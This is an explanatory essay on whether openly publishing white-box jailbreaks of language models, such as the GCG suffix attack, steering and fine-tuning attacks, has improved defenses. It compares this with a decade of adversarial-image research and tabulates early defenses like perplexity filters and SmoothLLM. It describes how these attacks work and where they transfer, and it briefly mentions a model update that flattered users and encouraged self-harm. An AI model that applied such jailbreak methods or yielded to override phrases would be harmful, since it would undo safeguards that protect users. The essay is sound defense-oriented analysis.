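# Does publishing white-box jailbreaks change defense research?

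## What is published, and what would count as an effect

Companies that release chat models train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with weapons or fraud. A jailbreak is any method that makes a model comply with such requests anyway. White-box jailbreaks rely on access to the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its output) or to the signals that pass through it as it runs. Researchers have mostly published these attacks openly, often with working code, reasoning that defenders cannot fix a weakness they have not seen. If so, publication should change defense research, and the years since the main attacks appeared offer some evidence on whether it has.

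### Safety training and white-box access

A language model trained only on internet text will continue almost any text, harmful or not, so developers train it further to refuse harmful requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic method, which is to fine-tune the model (train it further) on harmful queries paired with refusals. The model also learns to associate innocent wording in those queries with refusal, so it may refuse harmless questions. Developers commonly add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the model is trained to give answers more like the ones they preferred.

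A further step, adversarial training, bears most directly on the case for publishing. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers build attacks on their own model and then train it to refuse them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it. A published attack supplies such examples. The same report describes the result as a cat-and-mouse game, because attackers keep finding attacks that the last round of training did not cover.

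An ordinary user has only black-box access, meaning they can type something in and read what comes out. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines white-box access as full access to the system, including the weights, the activations (intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a text), the gradients (which show how a small change in an input or a weight would change the output), and the ability to fine-tune. Grey-box access is in between, with some internal signals available. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box testing to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. White-box access mainly gives an attacker more feedback. A failed attempt through a chat window returns little more than a refusal, whereas gradients indicate which change would bring the model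 closer to complying. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks and defenses, say this richer feedback makes the search for such changes efficient.

Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, so everyone has white-box access to it, and nobody can revoke that access. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. After OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than 3 million times a month. The developer of an open-weight model can release a corrected version, but the correction works only where downstream developers choose to adopt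 it (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*), and someone who wants the unsafe behavior will keep the old copy.

An older parallel is a method, published by a researcher in 2003, for deriving a building's master key from one ordinary key (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*). The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system in each building. A published attack on a closed model can lead to a fix for every user at once, whereas one on an open-weight model can at best improve the next release.

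White-box attacks differ in what the attacker changes:

- **The input.** The attacker leaves the model alone and uses its gradients to search for text that, added to a harmful request, makes the model comply. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a method from 2023, is the best-known example. Its product is a piece of text, so an attacker can run the search on an open model and try the result on a closed one.
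- **The activations.** The attacker alters the numbers inside the model while it runs, a technique that researchers call steering. A 2024 paper found a "refusal direction", a single direction in a model's activations that governs much of its refusing.
- **The weights.** In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker trains the model further until its safety behavior weakens or disappears.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on inputs, activations and weights against the same set of models. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also treats attacks on activations and attacks on weights as separate families. Altering activations or weights normally requires a copy of the model, but some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through a paid service, and attackers have used these services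 too. Che and colleagues also found that a model's weakness to tampering predicts how well it withstands input attacks its defenders had not prepared for. If this holds beyond the variants of one small model they tested, white-box attacks are also useful to developers of closed models, who can run them privately on their own systems.

### The idea, the code and the tool

"Publishing an attack" can mean several things. A researcher can explain why a weakness exists and roughly how to exploit it. They can also release code that a competent programmer can run and adapt. Somebody, often not the original researcher, can then turn the attack into a packaged tool that works for people who understand neither the weakness nor the code.

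Shevlane and Dafoe give a finer list, running from basic insights through code, datasets and trained networks to easy-to-use tools, and ask who gains from each. They answer that the gains go to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a piece of knowledge but not to have discovered it. Releasing code changes little for an expert team, which can rebuild it from the paper. It changes more for less skilled people, and releasing a tool extends the zone to people with even less skill. The reasoning applies to defenders as much as attackers. A graduate student who wants to test a new defense against a known attack gains a good deal if they don't have to rebuild the attack first. Shevlane and Dafoe add that withholding code offers limited protection, because a paper often leads to further work that reduces the skill needed anyway.

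Most jailbreaks have public code. Of the 34 attacks that Xu and colleagues tabulate, 28 have it, including all six that require white-box access (the table leaves out fine-tuning attacks). Because so few attacks lack public code, it is hard to tell whether defenders responded to the code or to the idea behind it.

### Five outcomes

**Citations** are easy to count, but a paper can collect many without changing what anyone does. Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field*, labeled 1,969 citations in language-processing papers by hand. Of these, 1,021 only gave background, 344 drew a comparison or contrast, 365 used the cited paper's data or methods, and 22 extended them. The sample includes extra examples of some rare types, so these are not exact shares for the field. The pattern may be changing. *In-depth Research Impact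 Summarization through Fine-Grained Temporal Citation Analysis* (2025), which covers 70,000 citation passages, found that citations in computer science tend not to reveal impact, except in more recent papers. A defense paper that cites GCG may exist because of GCG, or it may only name GCG as a baseline or include it in a list of attacks.

Counting **new defenses** comes closer to testing the claim. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) does something similar by counting the attack and defense papers that surveys cite. But a count gives a defense that fails its first outside test the same weight as one that holds. According to Casper and colleagues, papers on defenses against fine-tuning often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, while in other teams' tests the best defenses last for around several hundred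 training steps. One step can include many examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but Casper and colleagues find that outside testers have broken even methods designed for tamper resistance. A count of papers also leaves out defenses that companies build but never describe publicly.

A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tests on which researchers compare models or defenses. Once an attack is part of a widely used benchmark, researchers have to test later defenses against it, which is a real form of influence. But a defense can do well against a known attack and fail against one designed for that particular defense, so researchers distinguish adaptive evaluation from running a standard list of tests. Xu and colleagues also complain that existing benchmarks typically reduce results to the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets the model to comply, although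 two attacks with similar rates may exploit different weaknesses. In *SoK*, another survey, Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that studies define success in incompatible ways. More testing on benchmarks therefore doesn't necessarily make models safer.

**Changes in released models** are the effect that would benefit the public, but the evidence for them depends on what companies choose to disclose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards. If a new model resists last year's attack, the developer may have trained against it, the model may differ in some unrelated way, or a filter outside the model may be catching the text. By developers' own figures, success rates for prompt injection, a related type of attack, have been falling, though Bengio and colleagues report that attackers with ten tries still succeed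 about half the time. The trend alone does not show whether any particular publication contributed to it.

**Misuse** is the harm that publication might do, and it is the most poorly documented of the five. Tse and colleagues write that developers of open-weight models cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a given misuse to its source. Casper and colleagues refer to thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, but the existence of a modified model does not show what anyone did with it. Even when a crime is well documented, it is seldom clear whether the offender learned the method from a paper, from a forum, or by trial and error. A short list of known incidents is therefore weak evidence that publication does little harm.

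### The counterfactual problem

Even if all five measures rise after an attack appears, we still don't know what would have happened if the researchers had published it later, in less detail, or not at all. This counterfactual is the main question, and nobody observes it directly.

In an invented example, researchers write 10 papers a year on defenses against some type of attack, and after a striking new attack appears, they write 40 a year. Over the same period, the whole field triples. At that pace the 10 papers would have become 30 anyway, so only 10 of the 30 additional papers exceed the trend, and even those may have other causes. The result depends heavily on the growth figure. If the field had doubled, the excess would be 20, and if it had quadrupled, there would be none.

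Growth on this scale is plausible. Hong and colleagues (2025) describe a surge of research on both jailbreaks and defenses within about two years. Researchers can at least measure growth and subtract it, but other explanations are harder to remove.

Timing is one reason the GCG paper's effect on defense research is hard to isolate. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, the same month the GCG paper came out. ChatGPT gave researchers a widely used product to worry about, and Llama 2 gave them a capable safety-trained model to experiment on. Either release could have drawn people into jailbreak defense without the GCG paper. A before-and-after comparison centered on the summer of 2023 would combine the effects of all three.

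Near-simultaneous discovery is a second difficulty. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists five teams that reported, in one form or another, that further training undoes a model's safety behavior. Che and colleagues date three of the five to 2023 and cite a sixth team from the same year. If any one of them had kept quiet, defenders would have learned much the same thing from the others. Shevlane and Dafoe call this "counterfactual publication", and they think researchers should disregard it when deciding whether to publish and instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That is sensible advice, and the distinction between one paper and the whole field also matters for measuring effects. Any single fine-tuning paper probably made little difference, but the practice of publishing such papers may still have made a large one, which comparing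 individual papers with each other will not reveal.

The same reasoning applies to defenders, who might have found the weakness on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that when the defenders are large technology companies with many AI researchers, they may be the most likely to find it.

Finally, some researchers publish both attacks and defenses. Andy Zou is first author of both the GCG paper and the 2024 paper on representation rerouting, a defense that works on a model's internal activations. A count of defenses published after GCG would include representation rerouting. But if discovering the attack led the researchers toward a defense, they could have pursued it without publishing the attack. Publication would then have added only what they learned from other people's responses.

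### Designs that would help

The most informative design adds a comparison group to a before-and-after series. Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) used this design in *Of Mice and Academics*. In the late 1990s, agreements involving the US National Institutes of Health made some genetically engineered mice cheaper for academics to obtain, but not others. The economists measured the change in follow-on research for papers linked to the first group and subtracted the change for papers linked to the second. Follow-on research rose, and they found that greater openness brought in new researchers and more varied lines of work.

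The comparison is persuasive because the agreements came from outside. Jailbreak researchers, by contrast, choose for themselves what to publish and when, and a striking attack would attract attention under almost any publication policy. A suitable comparison group is also hard to find. Research on privacy attacks, for example, grows with the wider field, but if people leave that topic to work on jailbreaks, its decline will make the jailbreak paper's effect look larger than it was.

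Reading the citing papers addresses a different weakness, which is that raw citation counts don't show how each paper used the attack. The reader records whether a paper mentions the attack, compares something with it, runs it to test a defense, or builds a defense on the mechanism it exposed. This is slow. Jurgens and colleagues had two trained annotators label every citation and then resolved the disagreements, and they found that some sentences looked like mere background until one read the sentence before. Software is probably not a reliable substitute. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) found that language models did worse on citations central to a paper's argument, apparently because they match surface wording, and those are the citations that matter here. Human annotators also disagree. In the study of 70,000 passages, two annotators judging whether a citation revealed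 impact reached an agreement score of 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Even a perfect classification would show only that a defense used a particular attack, not whether another attack would have served the same purpose.

Staggered release could separate the effect of an idea from the effect of its code. If a paper comes out in January and its code in June, a rise in defenses or misuse that begins only in June is probably due to the code. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss two early cases involving language models. In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages, holding back the larger versions. A University of Washington team published the code for Grover, a fake news generator built to help detect fake news, but for several months gave the larger trained model only to researchers who requested it. Replication can undermine a staggered release. Two master's students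 at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their own version, partly to show that the delay was futile.

Rough estimates already exist of how much public code adds to a paper's citations. *Position* (2026) reports that papers with public code at five large AI conferences between 2021 and 2025 averaged more than twice the citations of papers without it, but describes this as a correlation. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) cites an earlier study that matched similar papers and estimated a gain of about 20% after a code repository appeared. In its own data, from a Brazilian conference, *Eleven Years of BRACIS* found no robust advantage once a few outlying papers were removed. These figures come from different sets of papers, so the difference between them is not a clean measure of bias. Still, the raw comparison shows a much larger gain than the matched one, which is good reason to distrust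 any raw count of what followed a jailbreak paper.

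## The precedent: adversarial images, 2013 to 2026

Research on image classifiers offers a longer test of the claim that publishing attacks helps defenders. People in this field have published white-box attacks for more than a decade, and since about 2020 many of them have measured defenses the same way, so we can track how much defenses have improved.

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and outputs a label such as "horse" or "truck". An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the model get it wrong. A person looking at an altered picture of a horse usually still sees a horse.

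### From the first attack to public code

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They also found that an image altered to fool one network often fooled others, including networks with a different design or different training data. Because of this property, called transfer, a white-box attack on one model can threaten another model whose weights the attacker has never seen. The paper also proposed adding the altered images to the training data, which is the idea behind the main defense, but its method of finding the images was too slow to make this practical. A separate team led by Battista Biggio published attacks on classifiers the same year, so the weakness would probably have become known around then even if Szegedy and colleagues had not published.

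In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced a faster attack that needs only one gradient calculation per image. A network trained to read handwritten digits misread 89.4% of the images they altered this way. They described knowledge of the flaw as "an opportunity to fix it" and did not discuss misuse. The method is one line of mathematics, so a competent reader hardly needed code.

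Publishing attack code soon became normal. The CleverHans library, documented in the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), collected published attacks so that researchers could test new defenses against them without rebuilding each one.

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, then both at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the most explicit reason for releasing code. They attacked defensive distillation, in which the developer trains one network and then trains a second on the first one's graded outputs (say, 90% horse and 10% dog) instead of on plain labels. In early tests, distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner reported in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that a slightly modified standard attack fooled a distilled network on 96.4% of digit images.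 Distillation had changed the scale of some numbers inside the network, which made the unmodified attack fail but left the network as easy to fool as before.

A month later, Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced three stronger attacks that succeeded on every image, with or without distillation. Carlini and Wagner released all the code for the attacks and for training the models they had attacked, so that others could test other defenses. They also suggested that anyone proposing a defense should at least test it against these attacks before trusting it.

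Researchers seem to have seen little risk in publishing all this, but they seldom explained why, so their reasons partly have to be inferred. Carlini and Wagner took the threat seriously, and their paper mentions self-driving cars, voice commands and malware detectors. But they attacked networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes) and the larger ImageNet collection. These are research datasets, and fooling a network trained on them harms nobody. To make use of an altered image, an attacker also needs a working system that relies on a classifier, a way to feed it the image, and something to gain from the wrong label. Other researchers probably had the most immediate use for the code.

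### A defense with an attack inside it

Adversarial training is the clearest case of a published attack becoming a defense. Instead of training the network on ordinary images alone, the developer attacks the images first and trains the network to label the altered versions correctly. As the network changes, so do the alterations that fool it, and the attack has to run again at each step of training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the objective as an average over a distribution of labeled images. For a training set of $n$ images it becomes:

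$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}} L\big(f_{\theta}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $x_i$ is the $i$-th training image and $y_i$ is its correct label.
- $\delta_i$ is the change that the attacker makes to that image, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. In the usual CIFAR-10 test, $\mathcal{S}$ contains every change that moves no pixel value by more than 8/255 of its full range.
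- $f_{\theta}$ is the network and $\theta$ stands for its weights, so $f_{\theta}(x_i+\delta_i)$ is the network's output for the altered image.
- $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label.
- $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}$ takes the average over all $n$ images.

The attacker's problem is the inner maximum, which means finding the permitted change that makes the loss as large as possible. The developer looks for weights that make the average of those worst-case losses as small as possible, which is the outer minimum.

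The developer can't in practice compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so they approximate it by running an attack. If the attack is weak, the change it finds will have a loss well below the true maximum, and the network will learn to resist only the changes that this attack finds.

Experiments support this reasoning. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained their digit classifier against their own fast attack, its error rate on images altered by the attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained other networks on images with random noise of similar size, and those networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the attacked images. So the benefit came from training on the attack, not just from training on distorted images.

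The 17.9% figure, however, applies only to the attack used in training. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reports that networks trained against the fast attack do not withstand more complex ones, and that training against an attack that takes many small steps generalizes better. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry and colleagues, 2017) had found that training against such a multi-step attack produces resistance to attacks of that kind, whereas a white-box attacker could still reliably defeat networks trained on adversarial examples taken from similar networks. But Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that using the customary ten-step attack makes each round of training take nine times as much computation as ordinary training.

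Defenders therefore need a strong attack, but not necessarily a published one. Goodfellow and colleagues presented their attack and defense in the same paper, and they could have trained a more robust network without publishing their method. Publication mattered for everyone else. Seven years after Madry and colleagues' paper, Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory were still training their networks against the same type of multi-step attack.

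### Retests of published defenses

Many of the defenses that researchers proposed in these years worked in some other way, and most of them failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) appeared in February 2018, before that year's meeting of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. It examined the nine defenses from the conference whose authors claimed white-box robustness but offered no mathematical guarantee of it.

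Seven of the nine defenses relied on what Athalye and colleagues named obfuscated gradients. In such a defense the gradients are missing, random or misleading, so an attack that relies on them fails to find the images that would fool the network, although those images still exist. Athalye and colleagues evaluated the defenses adaptively, with attacks built for each type of obfuscation. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly, and they published their code. The remaining two of the nine were both forms of adversarial training, and one was Madry and colleagues' method.

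Two years later Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two others retested thirteen defenses from ICLR and two other leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS. By then researchers commonly tried adaptive attacks on their own defenses, as the creators of these thirteen had. Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen anyway, because the original attacks had been too weak or had targeted the wrong part of the defense. They had picked the thirteen to illustrate different mistakes, so the 2018 result, which covers every defense of its type at one conference, is a better guide to the failure rate. Still, the 2020 result shows that two years of public attacks had led researchers to test adaptively, but that they still did it poorly. A 2025 retest of language-model defenses had a similar outcome.

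The failures changed how the field evaluates defenses. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) published guidelines for testing defenses and noted that most papers proposing them "are quickly shown to be incorrect". Their co-authors included Goodfellow, Madry and Nicolas Papernot. Carlini and Wagner had broken Papernot's distillation defense three years earlier.

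In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that needs no tuning, so a researcher can't make a defense look strong by choosing poor attack settings. It includes modified versions of the multi-step attack that developers use in adversarial training, so in this case published attacks became part of the test for defenses. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, then used AutoAttack to rank defended networks on the same images under the same limits. Because someone can build a defense to suit a fixed test, RobustBench's maintainers also invite outsiders to submit results from adaptive attacks.

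### What the leaderboard has measured

RobustBench reports robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, with the 8/255 limit, an ordinary network scores about zero. Madry and colleagues' network scored about 44% when Croce and Hein tested it in 2020. The record went from 70.69% to 71.07% in 2023, according to Bartoldson and colleagues, who raised it to about 74% in 2024. Amini and colleagues then reached 75.28%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists their network as the most robust of the 98 in RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 category, none of which is from later than 2024.

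This improvement is real, and researchers measured it with a test designed to catch false claims. It's less clear how much of it came from publishing attacks. The first step, from roughly zero to 44%, depended directly on having a strong attack to train against. Much of the later gain has other causes. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute improvements to larger networks and to more and better training images, and they trained their own best model on 300 million computer-generated images. The attack used in training hardly changed. So the hundreds of attacks published after 2017 can't have contributed much to the gains from training, although some of them helped show which defenses were worth building on.

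The newest record also calls for slight caution. Amini and colleagues added a filter to the network without retraining it. The filter flattens small variations in the network's internal signals, and no gradient passes through within the flattened range. This could hinder gradient-based attacks even if the network is no more robust, which was the problem in 2018. AutoAttack offers some protection against this because it includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, but an adaptive test matters more than usual for this kind of defense.

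Defended networks also do worse on ordinary images. Bunzel found that the CIFAR-10 record holder among robust networks labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, against 99.5% for the best undefended network. Bunzel could match 96 of the 98 robust networks to an undefended network of the same or a closely related design, and the average gap between them was 7.6 percentage points. A company that uses adversarial training would have to accept more mistakes on ordinary images in exchange for protection against an attacker it may never meet. On ImageNet, whose pictures are larger and more varied, Amini and colleagues' best robust accuracy was 62.12%, even though the permitted changes are half as large as on CIFAR-10.

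The remaining gap is unlikely to close soon. By extrapolating from networks of different sizes, Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% however much computing power developers use. They estimate that matching human performance, which is also around 90%, would take about 10<sup>30</sup> operations with current methods, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. In a small study, they found that about a tenth of the altered images no longer matched their original labels even to people, so some of the failures recorded on the leaderboard are due to a flaw in the test.

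### Thousands of papers

A large body of research lies behind these gains. Carlini kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples, with no filter for quality. A reading list by Carlini (2018), last updated in November 2019, linked to more than 1,000 of them. The full list had reached 13,697 papers when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*.

A research group at Waseda University has continued the list with a simple classifier that scores each new paper by the words it contains. The classifier was trained on Carlini's entries, and the group includes any paper that scores at least 40%. By September 1, 2026, this had added 2,806 papers in just under a year. On papers held back from training, the classifier was nearly perfect at ranking those on Carlini's list above others (0.998 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). That doesn't show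 that 40% is the right cutoff, however, and the subject has shifted. The entries for August 2026 include many papers on jailbreaks and on instructions hidden in text that a language model reads. One paper, with a score of 73%, is about detecting SQL injection, an ordinary attack on web databases. The count of 2,806 is therefore generous, and neither total separates attacks from defenses.

Many of the later attacks may have added little. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025) tests 23 transfer attacks against 11 defenses and Google's commercial image-recognition service. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops adversarial images on one network and uses them against another. The researchers sorted the attacks into five categories and gave similar attacks comparable settings, which earlier evaluations often had not done. An early attack called DI then outperformed all the later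 attacks of its type. The later ones had apparently looked better because of how their creators tested them. A defender who had prepared for DI would have learned little from the later papers about how strong this type of attack can be.

This finding covers one family of attacks, and a weak attack paper can still contain a useful idea. The same study found that DiffPure, a leading defense against white-box attacks, was vulnerable to transfer attacks, which defenders would want to know. Still, the first finding and the fact that adversarial training kept using the same attack suggest that a few early publications provided most of the benefit, and that the benefit of publishing one more attack fell quickly.

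### How far the comparison holds

A successful jailbreak may directly give an attacker what they wanted, such as instructions or fraudulent text, whereas a misread image is useful to an attacker only if another system acts on the mistake. Widely used chat models and downloadable weights also give attackers real targets from the first day. The relaxed publication norms of image research developed around networks that mostly had no users, so the fact that they caused little visible trouble is weak evidence that they are safe for language models.

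The fixes for adversarial images and jailbreaks also differ. Blocking one adversarial image achieves almost nothing, because the attacker can run the search again and find another. The developer has to retrain the network, which is expensive and lowers its accuracy. The company behind a closed language model can at least block a particular jailbreak text for all its users. Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled*, complain that developers tend to patch only the specific attack and leave similar ones open. Even these patches can be slow. By their account, one simple and widely known phrase overrode developers' instructions to OpenAI's models for 22 months, until July 2024. When an attack is an automatic search, as GCG is, the attacker can get around blocked texts by searching for new ones, much as with images.

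The deepest difference between image attacks and jailbreaks is that success is harder to define for jailbreaks. In the formula for adversarial training, the correct label $y_i$ is known and the set of permitted changes $\mathcal{S}$ has a precise boundary. A jailbreaker can write any text at all, and no simple loss function measures whether a free-form answer is harmful. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), co-written by Carlini, argues that researchers could specify an attacker's aim clearly for classifiers, but for language models they fall back on very general definitions, such as not producing outputs that could harm others. Developers can still train against jailbreaks, but they have to decide which answers count as failures, and different teams decide differently. This makes it much harder to keep a single record comparable to RobustBench's,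 so if publishing jailbreaks had improved defenses as much as publishing image attacks did, the improvement would be harder to see.

Carlini himself doubts that the image work achieved very much. Williams-King and colleagues, drawing on a talk he gave in 2024, write that after some 9,000 papers nobody had found a satisfactory long-term defense. This is consistent with the leaderboard, because a network that mislabels a quarter of tiny pictures after barely visible changes is still not secure, even if it is better than its predecessors. They also report that he suggested the field may have made its problem "too difficult to solve" by giving attackers white-box access, and that securing language models may be even harder. Image researchers could test defenses against a weaker attacker, but the developer of an open-weight language model can't assume one, because everyone who downloads the model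 gets white-box access.

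## The 2023 suffix attack and the defenses that followed

Researchers had little success adapting gradient-based attacks from image classifiers to chat models until July 27, 2023, when Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which introduced the GCG attack. Most of its authors worked at Carnegie Mellon University or the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. Another co-author, Nicholas Carlini, had broken many of the image defenses described above.

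### The attack and its transfer to closed models

GCG needs white-box access to at least one model because it uses the model's gradients to search for a suffix, a short string of mostly meaningless text added after a harmful request. Zou and colleagues ran the search on Vicuna, an open model trained on ChatGPT's answers, and the resulting suffix worked on 98 of 100 requests that the search had not used. When they ran the search on Meta's Llama 2 instead, the suffix worked on 84.

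More surprisingly, suffixes found on open models also worked on closed ones. According to Carnegie Mellon University's July 2023 press release, *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the team had not set out to attack commercial chatbots. While they were discussing their attack on Meta's model, Zifan Wang tried it on ChatGPT, and it worked.

The team then tested closed models on 388 harmful requests and found these attack success rates:

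| Model | No attack | One suffix | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The companies have since replaced all these models, so the figures describe only the 2023 versions. The last column describes an attacker who tries one suffix after another. PaLM 2's figures are also somewhat inflated, because the team collected eight answers to each request and counted a success if any of them complied. Elsewhere the paper gives slightly higher figures for the two GPT models (87.9% and 53.6%), but *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, a set of slides by Wang, Zou and colleagues, uses the lower ones.

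Zou and colleagues doubted that the attack's 2.1% success rate on Claude 2 meant Anthropic had solved the problem. Image attacks transfer especially well between a network and another trained on its outputs. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, not Claude's, so the GPT models may have been easier targets. Claude's chat website also seemed to filter the user's text before it reached the model. With some manual preparation, the team got Claude 2 to comply with a request on which the suffix alone had failed.

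### What the researchers disclosed and released

Before publishing, the team shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, but they don't state how much notice they gave. They then released the paper, the code, some example suffixes and AdvBench, their test set of harmful requests and harmful strings. Because the idea and the code came out together, we can't tell from the timing of later defenses which mattered more.

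On the project's website, Zou and colleagues defended releasing everything. They argued that the techniques were simple, that similar ones had appeared before, and that the attack "ultimately would be discoverable by any dedicated team". Handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating, so they thought the release would add little harm for the time being. They expected the danger to grow once companies connected models to systems that act on their own, and they wanted people to know about the weakness before then. In the university's press release, co-author Matt Fredrikson added that learning to mount an attack is often the first step toward stopping it.

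If GCG was easy to discover, that weakens both the case that publishing it did harm and the case that it helped. If any dedicated team could have found the attack, publication enabled few new attackers, but defenders could have found it too. Publication would help defenders most if attackers were likely to find the method first and keep it secret. The four companies already knew about the attack from the private disclosure, so publication mainly gave them the benefit of outside researchers' work.

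### Five defenses that name GCG

By October 5, ten weeks after the GCG paper, four teams had posted defenses against its attack. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) proposed a filter for improbable text. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar filter and several other methods borrowed from image research. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed erase-and-check, which deletes tokens (words or pieces of words) and inspects what remains. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) proposed making random changes to the prompt. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) added a fifth defense, circuit breakers, in June 2024.

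| Defense | First posted | Days after GCG | Idea | Reported result | Authors shared with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter (Alon and Kamfonas) | August 2023 | 5–35 | Flag prompts whose text is improbable, taking their length into account. | Caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts and none of 23 human-written jailbreaks. | None |
| Baseline defenses (Jain and colleagues) | September 2023 | 36–65 | Filter out improbable prompts, or have another model paraphrase each prompt first. | The filter caught nearly all GCG prompts. Paraphrasing cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 79% to 5%. | None |
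| Erase-and-check (Kumar and colleagues) | September 2023 | 36–65 | Delete tokens from the prompt and run a safety filter on every shortened version. | Guarantees that a suffix up to a set length can't hide a harmful prompt that the filter would otherwise catch. Performed well on safe prompts. | None |
| SmoothLLM (Robey and colleagues) | October 5, 2023 | 70 | Copy the prompt several times, change random characters in each copy, and follow the majority of the model's responses. | Cut GCG's success from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1%. | None |
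| Circuit breakers (Zou and colleagues, 2024) | June 2024 | 310–339 | Retrain the model so that its internal processing goes off course when it begins a harmful answer. | Cut GCG's success from 44.5% to 2.5% on Llama 3 8B and from 88.7% to 11.2% on Mistral 7B. | Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson |

Each range of days covers the whole month in which a paper appeared. Robey and colleagues later revised their SmoothLLM paper, and the results reported here come from a June 2024 version.

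### Filtering out gibberish

GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, and the two filters exploit this. They measure perplexity, which is high when a language model gives the text a low probability. For a prompt $x$ of $t$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left[-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right]$$

Here $p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigns to token $i$ given the tokens before it. The perplexity would be 20 if every token had a probability of 1 in 20, and 1,000 if every token had a probability of 1 in 1,000.

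Alon and Kamfonas ran the released GCG code for 50 hours to produce 1,407 prompts. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000 under GPT-2, a small, older model. A simple perplexity cutoff still worked badly because some ordinary prompts score even higher, especially short phrases, code and text in languages other than English. Many of these ordinary prompts are short, whereas GCG prompts are long, so a classifier trained on both perplexity and length did much better than the cutoff.

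This defense missed every human-written jailbreak in the test, because those read like normal text. Users were already exploiting these widely circulated jailbreaks, so the defense addressed only the newly published threat.

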